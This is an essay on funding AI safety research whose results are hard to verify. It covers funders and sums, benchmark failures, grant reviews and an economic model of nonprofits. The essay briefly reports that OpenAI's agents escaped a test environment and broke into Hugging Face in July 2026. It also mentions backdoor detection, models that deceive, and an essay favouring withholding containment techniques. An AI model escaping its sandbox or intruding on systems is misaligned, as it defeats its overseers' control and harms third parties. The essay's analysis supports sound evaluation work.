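# Funding AI safety research when its results are hard to verify

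## Who pays for AI safety research, and why paying for it is difficult

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues aims its makers never intended. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba says the field centres on whether the systems themselves are truthful, reliable and aligned with what people want. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and runs the AI resilience team at the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company. He is concerned with models that deceive people or pursue goals outside their design. Work on such failures ranges from programming to something close to philosophy, and funders will find some results much easier to check than others.

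Suppose a team builds a tool for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when a certain phrase appears. An outsider plants backdoors in twenty models, leaves twenty more clean, and asks the team to identify which of the forty have backdoors. Someone with no background in the field could score the tool by counting how many models it classified correctly.

An interpretability claim is harder to check. Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model to learn how it produces its answers, and they might report that a certain pattern of activity marks statements the model treats as false. A reviewer can suppress the pattern and see whether the answers change. A change would show that the pattern affects the answers, but the pattern may track something that often accompanies falsehood, such as odd wording, rather than falsehood itself. It may also behave differently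 on untested text.

Other researchers write arguments about systems that do not exist yet. One might argue that a system trained to win the approval of human raters will, once it understands them well enough, learn to please them rather than inform them. A reviewer can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but nobody can yet observe whether the premises will hold for future systems, and the grant will have ended long before that becomes clear.

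### Who pays, and how much

AI companies pay for a good deal of safety research, mostly by employing the researchers. Zaremba writes that they invest substantial resources in model safety but gives no figure. Such a figure would be hard to define because, as Cristian Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, spending on safety is difficult to separate from spending on a better product. Companies also support outside researchers. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA committed five years of computing power, which it valued at $250 million, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Governments pay through research agencies and safety institutes, sometimes in partnership with the companies. The rest comes from foundations and individual donors, and most of that goes to nonprofits and universities.

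The fullest estimate for this last group is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, itself a nonprofit funding platform. The edition of 1 November 2026 covers thirteen funders. The amounts Manifund expected them to give in 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, and the known entries for 2025 to about $0.57 billion.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
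| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | The funder's stated plans |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | An estimate; the foundation has published no list of these grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target on a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | An upper limit for all its causes together |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100m | A sum it planned to "mobilize", from a job advertisement |
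| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32m | about $138m | Mostly plans and estimates |

The 2026 total is uncertain, and several of its faults make it too high. Some money is counted twice because larger funders give to smaller ones, which then make their own grants. Macroscopic's limit includes animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers model safety, but also biological and cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people. Funders also tend to announce commitments that grantees spend over several years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of the technology. Other faults make the total too low,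 since the bulletin leaves out governments, the companies' own research and a number of smaller foundations. Manifund also runs a database of grants, Trace, which could in principle resolve some of these problems, but software assigned most of its subject labels, and the sums for funders that do not report are guesses.

Estimates of AI safety funding depend about as much on how the field is defined as on how the money is counted. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, the pseudonymous forum writer PierreChuzeville (2026) put "strict" AI safety funding at only $0.22 billion in 2025. Coefficient Giving reports that it alone committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training programmes, events and the like). The two figures are hard to reconcile unless much of the security and fieldbuilding money falls outside the strict definition. Coefficient Giving reports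 $168 million for the same portfolio in 2024 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, so it seems fairly safe to put total funding for the broad field above $1 billion in 2026. The share that goes to research itself is smaller, and none of these figures isolates it.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the expected total. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Individual grantees often have several funders at once. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its commitments for 2025 came from Coefficient Giving, two other philanthropic funders, a university research centre and a fund backed by an industry body. An earlier edition of the *AI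 Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have been in the field for a long time. The growth in funding has come mostly from existing donors giving more.

That may change quickly. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, that AI fortunes will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, once Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. The figure is close to an earlier one by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who counted about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, of which donors might pay out a tenth each year. PierreChuzeville's model estimates how much would go to strict AI safety. In it, the annual sum rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the field could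 responsibly use only $0.92 billion. The model is one person's spreadsheet and rests on assumptions about share prices and donors' habits, so the precise numbers deserve little weight. But the worry behind them is reasonable, because money can arrive faster than people who know how to judge research.

The money can also disappear quickly. If AI companies lose value, TNW argues, the budget for scrutinising them will shrink just as the need for scrutiny grows. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, published *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* in November 2026, after Anthropic's listing. In it, he suspects that even donors outside the companies have much of their wealth tied to AI. One of the people he consulted replied that a crash may not matter much, since money for safety would be worth less in such a world. That depends on the cause of the crash. If share prices fell because progress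 had stalled, safety researchers would have more time and could manage with less money. If they fell after a serious accident, money for safety would be worth no less, so losing it would matter.

### Why the companies do not pay for enough of it

Economists call something a public good when one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Published knowledge comes close to this. If one company discovers how to stop models from deceiving their users and publishes the method, its rivals can copy it, and people who never paid for it are safer too. The company bears the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit, so it will tend to spend less than the total benefit would justify.

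Trout's version of the argument distinguishes the research companies will fund from the research they will neglect. Models that invent facts annoy customers and keep banks from using them. Fixing this would win business, so companies work hard on it. They have also refined the standard method of training models on human ratings. But a company competing for market share has little reason to pay for exploratory research. The costs come early and do not shrink if the result has few uses, and competitors benefit from the results. Exploratory research aimed at rare catastrophes also brings no dependable commercial advantage, because customers seldom notice when a disaster that was unlikely in any given year does not happen.

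His evidence is suggestive. He cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on the control of future, more capable systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. When the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, 70% still wanted more priority for it, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. The survey measures opinion, so it cannot show how large any shortfall is or who ought to fill it. Trout also works for a company that insures AI risks, and he argues for compulsory insurance, under which one specialised insurer might carry out safety research for the whole industry and capture benefits that now go to others. He concedes that such an insurer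 would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its customers' current products, so some of the research that is hardest to check would still need other funding.

A second reason to want outside money is independence. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood Research, which had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving the previous November. TNW reports that Berger defended the arrangement by saying that governments move slowly and that "you don't necessarily want" AI companies "regulating themselves".

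### What the payer cannot see

None of this yet explains why paying for safety research is difficult. Street lighting is also a public good, but a town council that pays for it can easily see whether the lights work.

Before a grant is made, applicants know more than the funder about their own ability and plans, which economists call hidden information. After the grant, the funder cannot observe how hard or how honestly they work, which is hidden effort. Ordinary buyers face both problems too, but they can mostly get around them by inspecting the goods, such as a loaf of bread, instead of supervising the producer.

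The research equivalent of the loaf is verifiable output, a result that funder and researcher, or a third party, can check well enough to make payment depend on it. How much turns on the checking comes out in a small calculation with invented numbers. Say that careful work raises the chance of a real success from 20% to 60% and costs the researcher $20,000 in extra time and trouble. If the funder can always tell success from failure, a reward of $50,000 for success is just enough to make the work worthwhile, since 40% of $50,000 is $20,000. Now let the funder's verdict be right only with probability *q*, for successes and failures alike. Careful work then raises the chance of payment by (2*q* − 1) × 40%, and the reward has to rise to

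*R* = $20,000 ÷ [(2*q* − 1) × 0.4].

When verdicts are right 75% of the time, *R* is $100,000. At 55% it is $500,000, and at 50%, where the verdict is a coin toss, no reward is large enough. Weak checking also attracts people with little to offer. With perfect checking, a person who takes the money and does only the minimum can expect $10,000. With 55% checking, the same person receives the $500,000 47% of the time, compared with 51% for a careful worker. This calculation leaves out people who would do careful work for its own sake. A funder has every reason to look for them, but whether an applicant is one of them is again hidden information.

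The backdoor tool is near the top of this scale of checking, the interpretability claim is somewhere in the middle, and the argument about future systems is close to the coin toss. Funders who cannot check the thing they want often use a proxy that they can measure, such as a count of papers or a score on a standard test. Coefficient Giving calls its dollar figures a proxy for how many opportunities it is finding that excite it, and says that its goal is progress on the problems, not the movement of money. These figures are the best documented in the field, but they reflect the funder's confidence in the research rather than the quality of the work.

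### Why so much of the work happens in nonprofits

Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar and economist, gave the standard account of why nonprofits exist in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). A donor who pays a relief organisation to feed strangers in another country, for example, never sees the food, and the intended recipients have no way to complain to the donor. If the organisation had owners, they could deliver less and keep the difference. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it, a rule Hansmann called the non-distribution constraint. This removes one strong motive for cheating, so donors who cannot judge quality have some reason to prefer a nonprofit.

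AI safety fits the pattern rather well. The donor buys research to benefit members of the public, many of them in the future, who have no way to tell whether they received anything. Coefficient Giving has adopted a similar restraint as an investor. Manifund reports that, by default, Coefficient Giving and its partner foundation give a malaria charity all their shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they back, so that no financial interest influences their funding of AI policy.

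The constraint forbids dividends, but it allows high salaries, pleasant offices, frequent travel, and years spent on questions the staff enjoy more than the ones that matter. Accounts are a poor guide to this kind of waste, because the same spending can have a good reason. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talented people, which is sensible given what AI companies pay. A raise that keeps an excellent researcher looks the same in a budget as a raise that rewards a comfortable one. The constraint also does not prevent honest mistakes, since a devoted team can spend ten years on a theory that is wrong.

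The funder can still choose how to pay. Push funding is money paid in advance to chosen people or organisations, and pull funding is money promised for a result, whoever produces it. Nearly all the sums in the table above are push funding, which depends heavily on choosing good recipients before the work starts, when the problem of hidden information is worst. Pull funding lets the funder judge the work once there is at least something to examine, though an argument about future systems may not be testable until those systems exist. Many arrangements between the two vary the timing, the payer and the judge, and each raises the question of whether a way of paying can make up for what the payer cannot see.

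## What can be measured in safety research, and how the measures fail

A funder who cannot watch researchers at work has to judge them by their results. In AI safety, four different problems make those results hard to judge, and a measure that addresses one often leaves the others unsolved.

The value of safety research may appear late or never. Suppose a company uses a new method to find and remove a dangerous tendency in a model before release. No accident follows, but perhaps none would have anyway. Doctors can't observe the infections a vaccine prevents either, but they can compare thousands of vaccinated people with thousands of unvaccinated people. Nobody can make that comparison for a catastrophe that would happen at most once.

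It is also hard to know what would have happened without the grant. If a company would have made the same discovery six months later, the grant only made it happen six months sooner.

It can be unclear whether funding even excellent safety research does more good than harm. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully prevents some accidents. It also makes the model more useful to criminals and more profitable to sell, and the profits help pay for more powerful models.

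Competent judges also disagree about which problems matter. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) concludes that alignment theory, which reasons from the expected dangers of future systems to what researchers should study now, is a counterproductive guide and that measurement should replace it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 forum essay, holds that outside money is better spent on ambitious work on future systems than on work resembling what companies already do. Panels from these two camps could read the same proposals with equal care and rank them very differently.

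Funders therefore rely on proxies. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it, but proxies can mislead funders even before that happens. If each project's score is its true value plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then a project that scores ten points above average is worth, on average, only five points more than an average project, and the other five points are luck. A funder who expects the top scorers to be as good as their scores will be disappointed even if nobody cheats. Once applicants learn which score counts, they can also raise it by inflating the error instead of improving the project.

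### Papers and citations

A published paper shows that a team finished something and, usually, that a few reviewers found no fatal fault in it. Citations show that other researchers noticed it. Authors can raise their paper count by splitting one result into three papers, and their citation count by writing surveys or trading citations with friends.

Papers also take less and less work to produce. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of the rise may come from authors becoming more open about using AI, and the pattern in safety research may differ. Still, a funder who once took ten papers as a sign of two years' work can hardly do so now.

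Citation counts do not distinguish between reasons for citing a paper. Some later researchers extended the measurements of Ren and colleagues to new models, and at least one used their numbers in a way the data do not justify, but each citation counts the same. The label "safety research" is no more reliable. Ren and colleagues describe a habit of treating a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it, though they do not measure how common this is.

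Counting papers can also penalise good conduct. A team that drops a hopeless idea after three months saves money but may have nothing to publish. Another team, studying how to contain dangerous systems, may have good reasons to keep its findings private.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Unlike a paper, it gives a funder a number that anyone can recompute. Researchers have built hundreds of benchmarks for safety, but it is less clear what their scores measure.

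Ren and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, put them on a common scale, and computed the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that varied most across the models. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, and they used it as each model's capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then ranked the models by capability and by safety and compared the two rankings using the Spearman correlation. It is 100% when the rankings match exactly, about zero when they are unrelated, and −100% when one reverses the other.

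| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long, hard texts understood (a test bed for supervising advanced systems) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral considerations recognised | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions avoided | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
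| Human-written jailbreaks | Disguised harmful requests refused | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | No mere echoing of the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Little knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A component that accounts for 71% of the variation will correlate at about 84%, the square root of 0.71, with a typical test that went into it. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore behave much like ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues judged that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A developer can raise such a score by training a larger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they suspect that researchers similarly describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers.

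The method has limits, some of which its inventors state. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. A high correlation across many models is little evidence about a technique that raises one model's score without changing its capabilities. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop controlling for capabilities once a benchmark becomes popular. A benchmark with a high correlation may also be an accurate measure of something that improves with scale, rather than a false measure of safety. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, the improvement is real, but a donor has less reason to pay for it because developers will supply it anyway.

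Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, uses the correlation between safety research and general capabilities to decide whether safety funding does harm. In this model, a fee on cooperation between AI developers pays for alignment research. If *F* is the flow of money and *ρ* is the correlation, the rate at which developers learn to make systems safe grows by *α*(1 − *ρ*)*F*, while the growth of capabilities speeds up by *κρF*, where *α* and *κ* are constants. Above some critical *ρ*, raising more money no longer makes the scheme work. The equations make it clear how funding could either help or harm, but they treat *ρ* as the share of the budget that advances capabilities, which a correlation between test scores does not measure. A team could build a benchmark with a correlation of 80% without speeding up any developer, and developers could still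 learn a valuable technique from a project with no correlation.

The models tested in *Safetywashing* are now old, but later work supports much of its case. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. Some may be faulty, or a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things, and the researchers do not choose between these explanations. When they divided the benchmarks into those judged by a language model and all the rest, a shared scoring method predicted which benchmarks would agree, but a shared subject did not. A funder who picks a benchmark by its name could easily pay to improve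 a different quality from the one they intended.

A benchmark can also reward an empty strategy. In R-Judge, a model reads records of AI agents at work and decides which are unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, worked out what happens if a model answers "unsafe" every time. It catches all the unsafe records, so its recall is 1. The share of its alarms that are correct, its precision, equals the share of unsafe records in the set, *π*. The headline score combines the two as

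*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2*π* ÷ (1 + *π*).

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, would have given the constant answer 0.5, the same as random guessing.

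Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. A funder who had commissioned only the smaller study might have built a programme around a trade-off that did not exist.

The tests also concentrate on dangers that people already understand. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 tested only known risks with prepared triggers, while two looked for wholly unforeseen behaviour. Most of the benchmarks count passes and failures, and only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks for agents. Of these, 24 measure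 only safety, so an agent that refuses every task might score well on them.

A safety score also does not directly measure harm. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often users make such requests. One older model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful content, which are similar rates. By the proposed measure, however, it gives hateful answers about six times as often as harmful answers about self-harm, roughly once in 15,000 queries compared with once in 90,000. The measure does not account for how much damage each answer does.

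### Tests with right answers fail as well

The vagueness of safety does not fully explain these failures, because capability benchmarks have also been unreliable, even though a computer can check the answers.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems that were taken from real software projects and screened by human reviewers. A model submits a repair, and automatic tests check whether it works. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular details of the code and so rejected repairs that worked. These percentages do not apply to the whole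 benchmark, because the audit covered only problems the model had trouble with. But it found 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% of the full set was faulty.

MEXC's *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed* reports that the company also found that leading models had trained on the solutions. A contract that paid for higher scores would have paid partly for memorized solutions and partly for guessing what the test writers had in mind. Switching to the intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro, would not have solved the problem. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that a similar audit found serious faults in about 30% of that test's 731 public tasks.

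FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how a test can stop being useful as models improve. It launched in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems, some of which would take an expert weeks. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score at launch was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later recorded 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* recorded 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, QbitAI reported, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, about 14 months after launch. If a funder in 2025 had promised a team a bonus for bringing some model to 50% by the end of 2026, the team would have received it because of general progress in AI, even if it had done no work.

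The test also changed over time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists two faulty problems discovered in January 2026, one of them caused by the grading software. According to Epoch's page on the second version, the June update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A contract would need rules for handling such corrections and for who can see the questions. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, and a funder paying for results would have had to check whether it exploited that access. The scores give no sign that it did, since GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on those problems and 55% on the ones Epoch withheld.

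The literature review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) treats such corrections as signs of a maturing field. That seems right for science, because a later paper can use the better test, but a funder who has already paid on the strength of the old one cannot easily get the money back. Epoch's next attempt, *FrontierMath Erdős* by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids some of these faults. Its tasks are 68 open problems, so there is no answer key to leak. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them within a budget of $300 per problem. A proof-checking program verifies each solution, but few questions in AI safety come in a form that such a program could read.

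### Adoption by AI companies

A company that builds a research method into its products risks its own time and money, so adoption is better evidence that the method is useful than a polite review is. But companies also adopt methods for other reasons, such as publicity, and a researcher with friends at a company may get a method adopted more easily than a better researcher without them.

A measure can become widely used without being valid, as happened with BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. A biased model might name the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result reported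 in recent commercial releases. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind and other developers for presenting a related BBQ score as a safety result, although BBQ included the questions behind that score only for comparison.

Adoption also doesn't show what a company would have done without outside help. The main argument of the forum essay *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* is that outside funding can replace the company's own, because a company will spend on safety until another dollar there brings it as much commercial benefit as another dollar spent on capabilities. If a company would spend $10 million on tests for harmful answers, and donors supply $3 million worth of equally good tests, the company needs to spend only $7 million. The total stays at $10 million, and the company has $3 million more to spend elsewhere, perhaps on racing its rivals.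 Outside money adds nothing to the total until it exceeds $10 million.

The writer also describes a mechanism that works like a thermostat. Visible accidents make companies, governments and the public more aware of risk. Awareness leads to more safety effort, the effort prevents accidents, and awareness falls. Research that prevents a small accident may also prevent the alarm that would have led to better rules. The writer argues that companies' incentives to invest in safety rose sharply after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, so donors should now worry more about displacing the companies' own spending.

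The dollar-for-dollar result needs strong assumptions. The outside work has to be a close substitute for something the company would otherwise buy, and the company has to know about it and trust it. The company also has to be spending money on such work already, or there is no spending to crowd out. Trout's argument about exploratory research suggests that companies spend close to nothing on much of the field. The essay accepts this, and exempts ambitious alignment research and methods for verifying treaties.

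Much research also changes what safety costs, rather than replacing something the developer would have bought anyway. If a new technique halves the cost of monitoring an agent, a company may well monitor more. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* uses a similar model of a developer weighing safety against usefulness but reaches less pessimistic conclusions. Evidence about which risks are serious helps the developer direct its effort. And if extra capability brings diminishing returns, a developer with more resources will spend more on safety too, so the $3 million in the example need not all go to the race.

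The equilibrium argument lacks a measurement. A good test would be to check whether companies cut a line of safety work after donors began to fund it, but this is difficult when nobody can say what companies spend. In discussing the Hugging Face break-in, the writer explains the accident by saying that OpenAI's effort had fallen below the equilibrium, and the response by saying that the equilibrium has since moved up. Almost any sequence of events would fit if both explanations are allowed, so the break-in does not settle whether the argument is right.

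The thermostat argument also leads to risky advice. The writer would prefer companies to hold back techniques for containing AI systems until the systems could take over without them, so that early failures stay visible. Someone would have to recognise that moment early enough, and the writer admits being unsure how long the preparations would take. The writer concedes in a footnote that small early accidents might prompt enough work to prevent the large ones that would change policy. Some outside research also makes accidents more visible, as the outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in did.

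The argument is most convincing for work closely related to a company's products. But if a company adopts work quickly and outsiders can test it easily, the company often had reason to pay for it itself. A funder looking for the largest counterfactual effect will therefore tend to fund research that is harder to measure, even if the funder also wants proof of results.

### Trainees, expert ratings and forecasts

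Funders who pay for training programmes can count how many graduates find jobs in AI safety. The number shows whether people stay in the field and whether employers want them. A programme can raise it by admitting people who were about to get such jobs anyway, which would look like excellent teaching. To separate the effect of teaching from that of selection, a funder would have to compare graduates with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Even then, every job counts equally, including one in which a good safety researcher ends up improving a company's products.

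Expert ratings can capture things that counts cannot, such as whether a failed experiment was sensible. But applicants can learn what the experts like and write accordingly. Experts can also miss faults, as when the reviewers who screened SWE-bench Verified's problems let through at least 82 that later reviewers found faulty. Those were programming problems with written tests, and it is much harder to judge whether a theory of deception will matter for future systems. Raters also bring their own views about which dangers are real. Replication and independent review can catch some errors, but they cannot determine which dangers deserve funding.

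A funder who cannot wait ten years for a panel to judge the research can ask forecasters now to predict the panel's judgment. Forecasts pool knowledge from many people, and forecasters who are rewarded for accuracy have a reason to be honest. But they are rewarded for predicting what the panel will say, even where it is mistaken or following a fashion. If the panel still cannot tell in ten years whether the research prevented any harm, its judgment will be a guess, and the forecast will only be a prediction of that guess.

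Forecasters also struggle with questions that have clear answers. Manifold's betting market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* at one point gave a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra passed that level in September, on the corrected problems. One surprise does not discredit the traders, because events with a 4% chance should sometimes happen. But the traders were predicting a published number, and no such number exists for someone predicting how experts will rate a piece of theory in 2036.

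### What became of past grants

Retrospective evaluations avoid some of this by looking at grants after results have had time to appear. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, examined two rounds of grants from a fund that supports AI safety among other causes. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched briefly for public information about each project, mostly without contacting anyone, and compared the findings with what one might have expected when the grant was made.

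| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or exceeded expectations. Between 41% and 76% of the money went to successes, depending on whether all the projects Sempere had little information about failed or all succeeded. That range is wide after two years, and it relies on Sempere's ratings alone. Sempere also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He was disappointed by the success rate at first, but then noted that it might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few large successes.

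The categories measure how a grant did against expectations, not how valuable it was. A $39,000 grant supported Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But as Sempere says, the important question is whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, and view counts don't measure that. Grantees who had already done similar work did noticeably better than others, so a track record may be more useful to a funder than a good proposal. However, a fund that relied on track records would miss newcomers.

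Missing information was poor evidence of failure. When Sempere followed up on some of the projects that lacked it, several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Less careful checks can miss such work. *Review of past grants* looked into a $100,000 grant from July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of switching off an AI system, and found no mention of the game online almost two years later. That is worrying for a product meant for the public, but it would mean much less for theoretical research.

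Sempere kept the grant-by-grant assessments private because a public and possibly mistaken verdict could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. Some grantees also prefer privacy. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported for the fund on 327 grants, worth $12.16 million, that it paid between January 2022 and April 2023. They note that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to describe their grants publicly. Outsiders cannot evaluate those grants, so only the fund that chose them can judge them.

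## How unmonitored money changes who runs nonprofits: the central model

When funders cannot tell good research from bad, their money may also affect who does the research. *When warm glow burns* (Aldashev, Jaimovich and Verdier, 2014) models an economy in which people choose between running a business and running a nonprofit. If donations are large and nobody monitors how managers spend them, people who want the money for themselves can replace people who care about the mission. A revised version, *Small is Beautiful*, appeared in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2018. Both papers are about charities and foreign aid, so applying the model to AI safety is an analogy.

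### The choice between a business and a nonprofit

Half the people in the model are motivated, meaning they care only about a nonprofit's results. The other half are unmotivated and care only about their own income. Outsiders cannot tell the two types apart. Everyone is equally skilled, and each person runs either one business or one nonprofit. A share *N* of the population runs nonprofits, and the remaining 1 − *N* runs businesses.

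Each business earns

*y* = *A* ÷ (1 − *N*)^(1 − *α*),

where *A* is the productivity of the economy and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. The more businesses there are, the less each one earns, perhaps because the first founders take the best ideas. When some owners leave to run nonprofits, the remaining businesses earn more.

Owners donate a share *δ* of their income for the warm glow, the satisfaction of giving itself, whatever the gift achieves. Aldashev and colleagues scale an owner's satisfaction from spending and giving together so that it equals *y*. Donors do not compare nonprofits, so every nonprofit gets the same amount. If *D* is the total of all donations, each nonprofit receives

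*D* ÷ *N* = *δy*(1 − *N*) ÷ *N*.

The manager alone decides how to spend this budget. An unmotivated manager takes all of it as pay, so her satisfaction is *D* ÷ *N*. A motivated manager takes no pay and spends everything on the mission. Her satisfaction equals the results, (*D* ÷ *N*)^*γ*, where *γ* is between 0 and 1 because each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Aldashev and colleagues defend the assumption of diminishing returns by arguing that nonprofits are most short of people who believe in the mission, and that money cannot easily buy more of them.

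With *γ* = 0.5, the results are the square root of the budget. A budget of 0.25 is worth 0.5 to a motivated manager and 0.25 to an unmotivated one, but a budget of 4 is worth 2 to the motivated manager and 4 to the unmotivated one. They value the job equally when the budget is 1, and unmotivated people value it more at any larger budget.

### Who ends up running the nonprofits

An unmotivated person is indifferent between the two jobs when *δy*(1 − *N*) ÷ *N* equals *y*. Business income cancels out of this equation, which leaves

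*N*₀ = *δ* ÷ (1 + *δ*).

If owners give away 10% of their income, *N*₀ is one eleventh, or about 9%, of the population. An unmotivated person earns more by running a nonprofit than by running a business if there are fewer nonprofits than that, and less if there are more.

When the share is *N*₀, each business earns *A*(1 + *δ*)^(1 − *α*), and each nonprofit has a budget of the same size. Who runs the nonprofits depends on whether this amount is above or below 1.

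If it is above 1, a motivated person gets less satisfaction from running a nonprofit than from running a business, so she chooses business. Unmotivated people run all the nonprofits and produce nothing. This is the low-performance equilibrium, which Aldashev and colleagues call the dishonest equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because nobody wants to change jobs.

If the number is below 1, motivated people prefer nonprofits and keep founding them after the share has passed *N*₀. Each new nonprofit shrinks the budgets of the others, so unmotivated people do better in business. Motivated people stop entering when they value both jobs equally, or when none of them are left in business. This is the high-performance equilibrium, originally called the honest equilibrium. The basic model has only one equilibrium for any given economy, unless the number is exactly 1.

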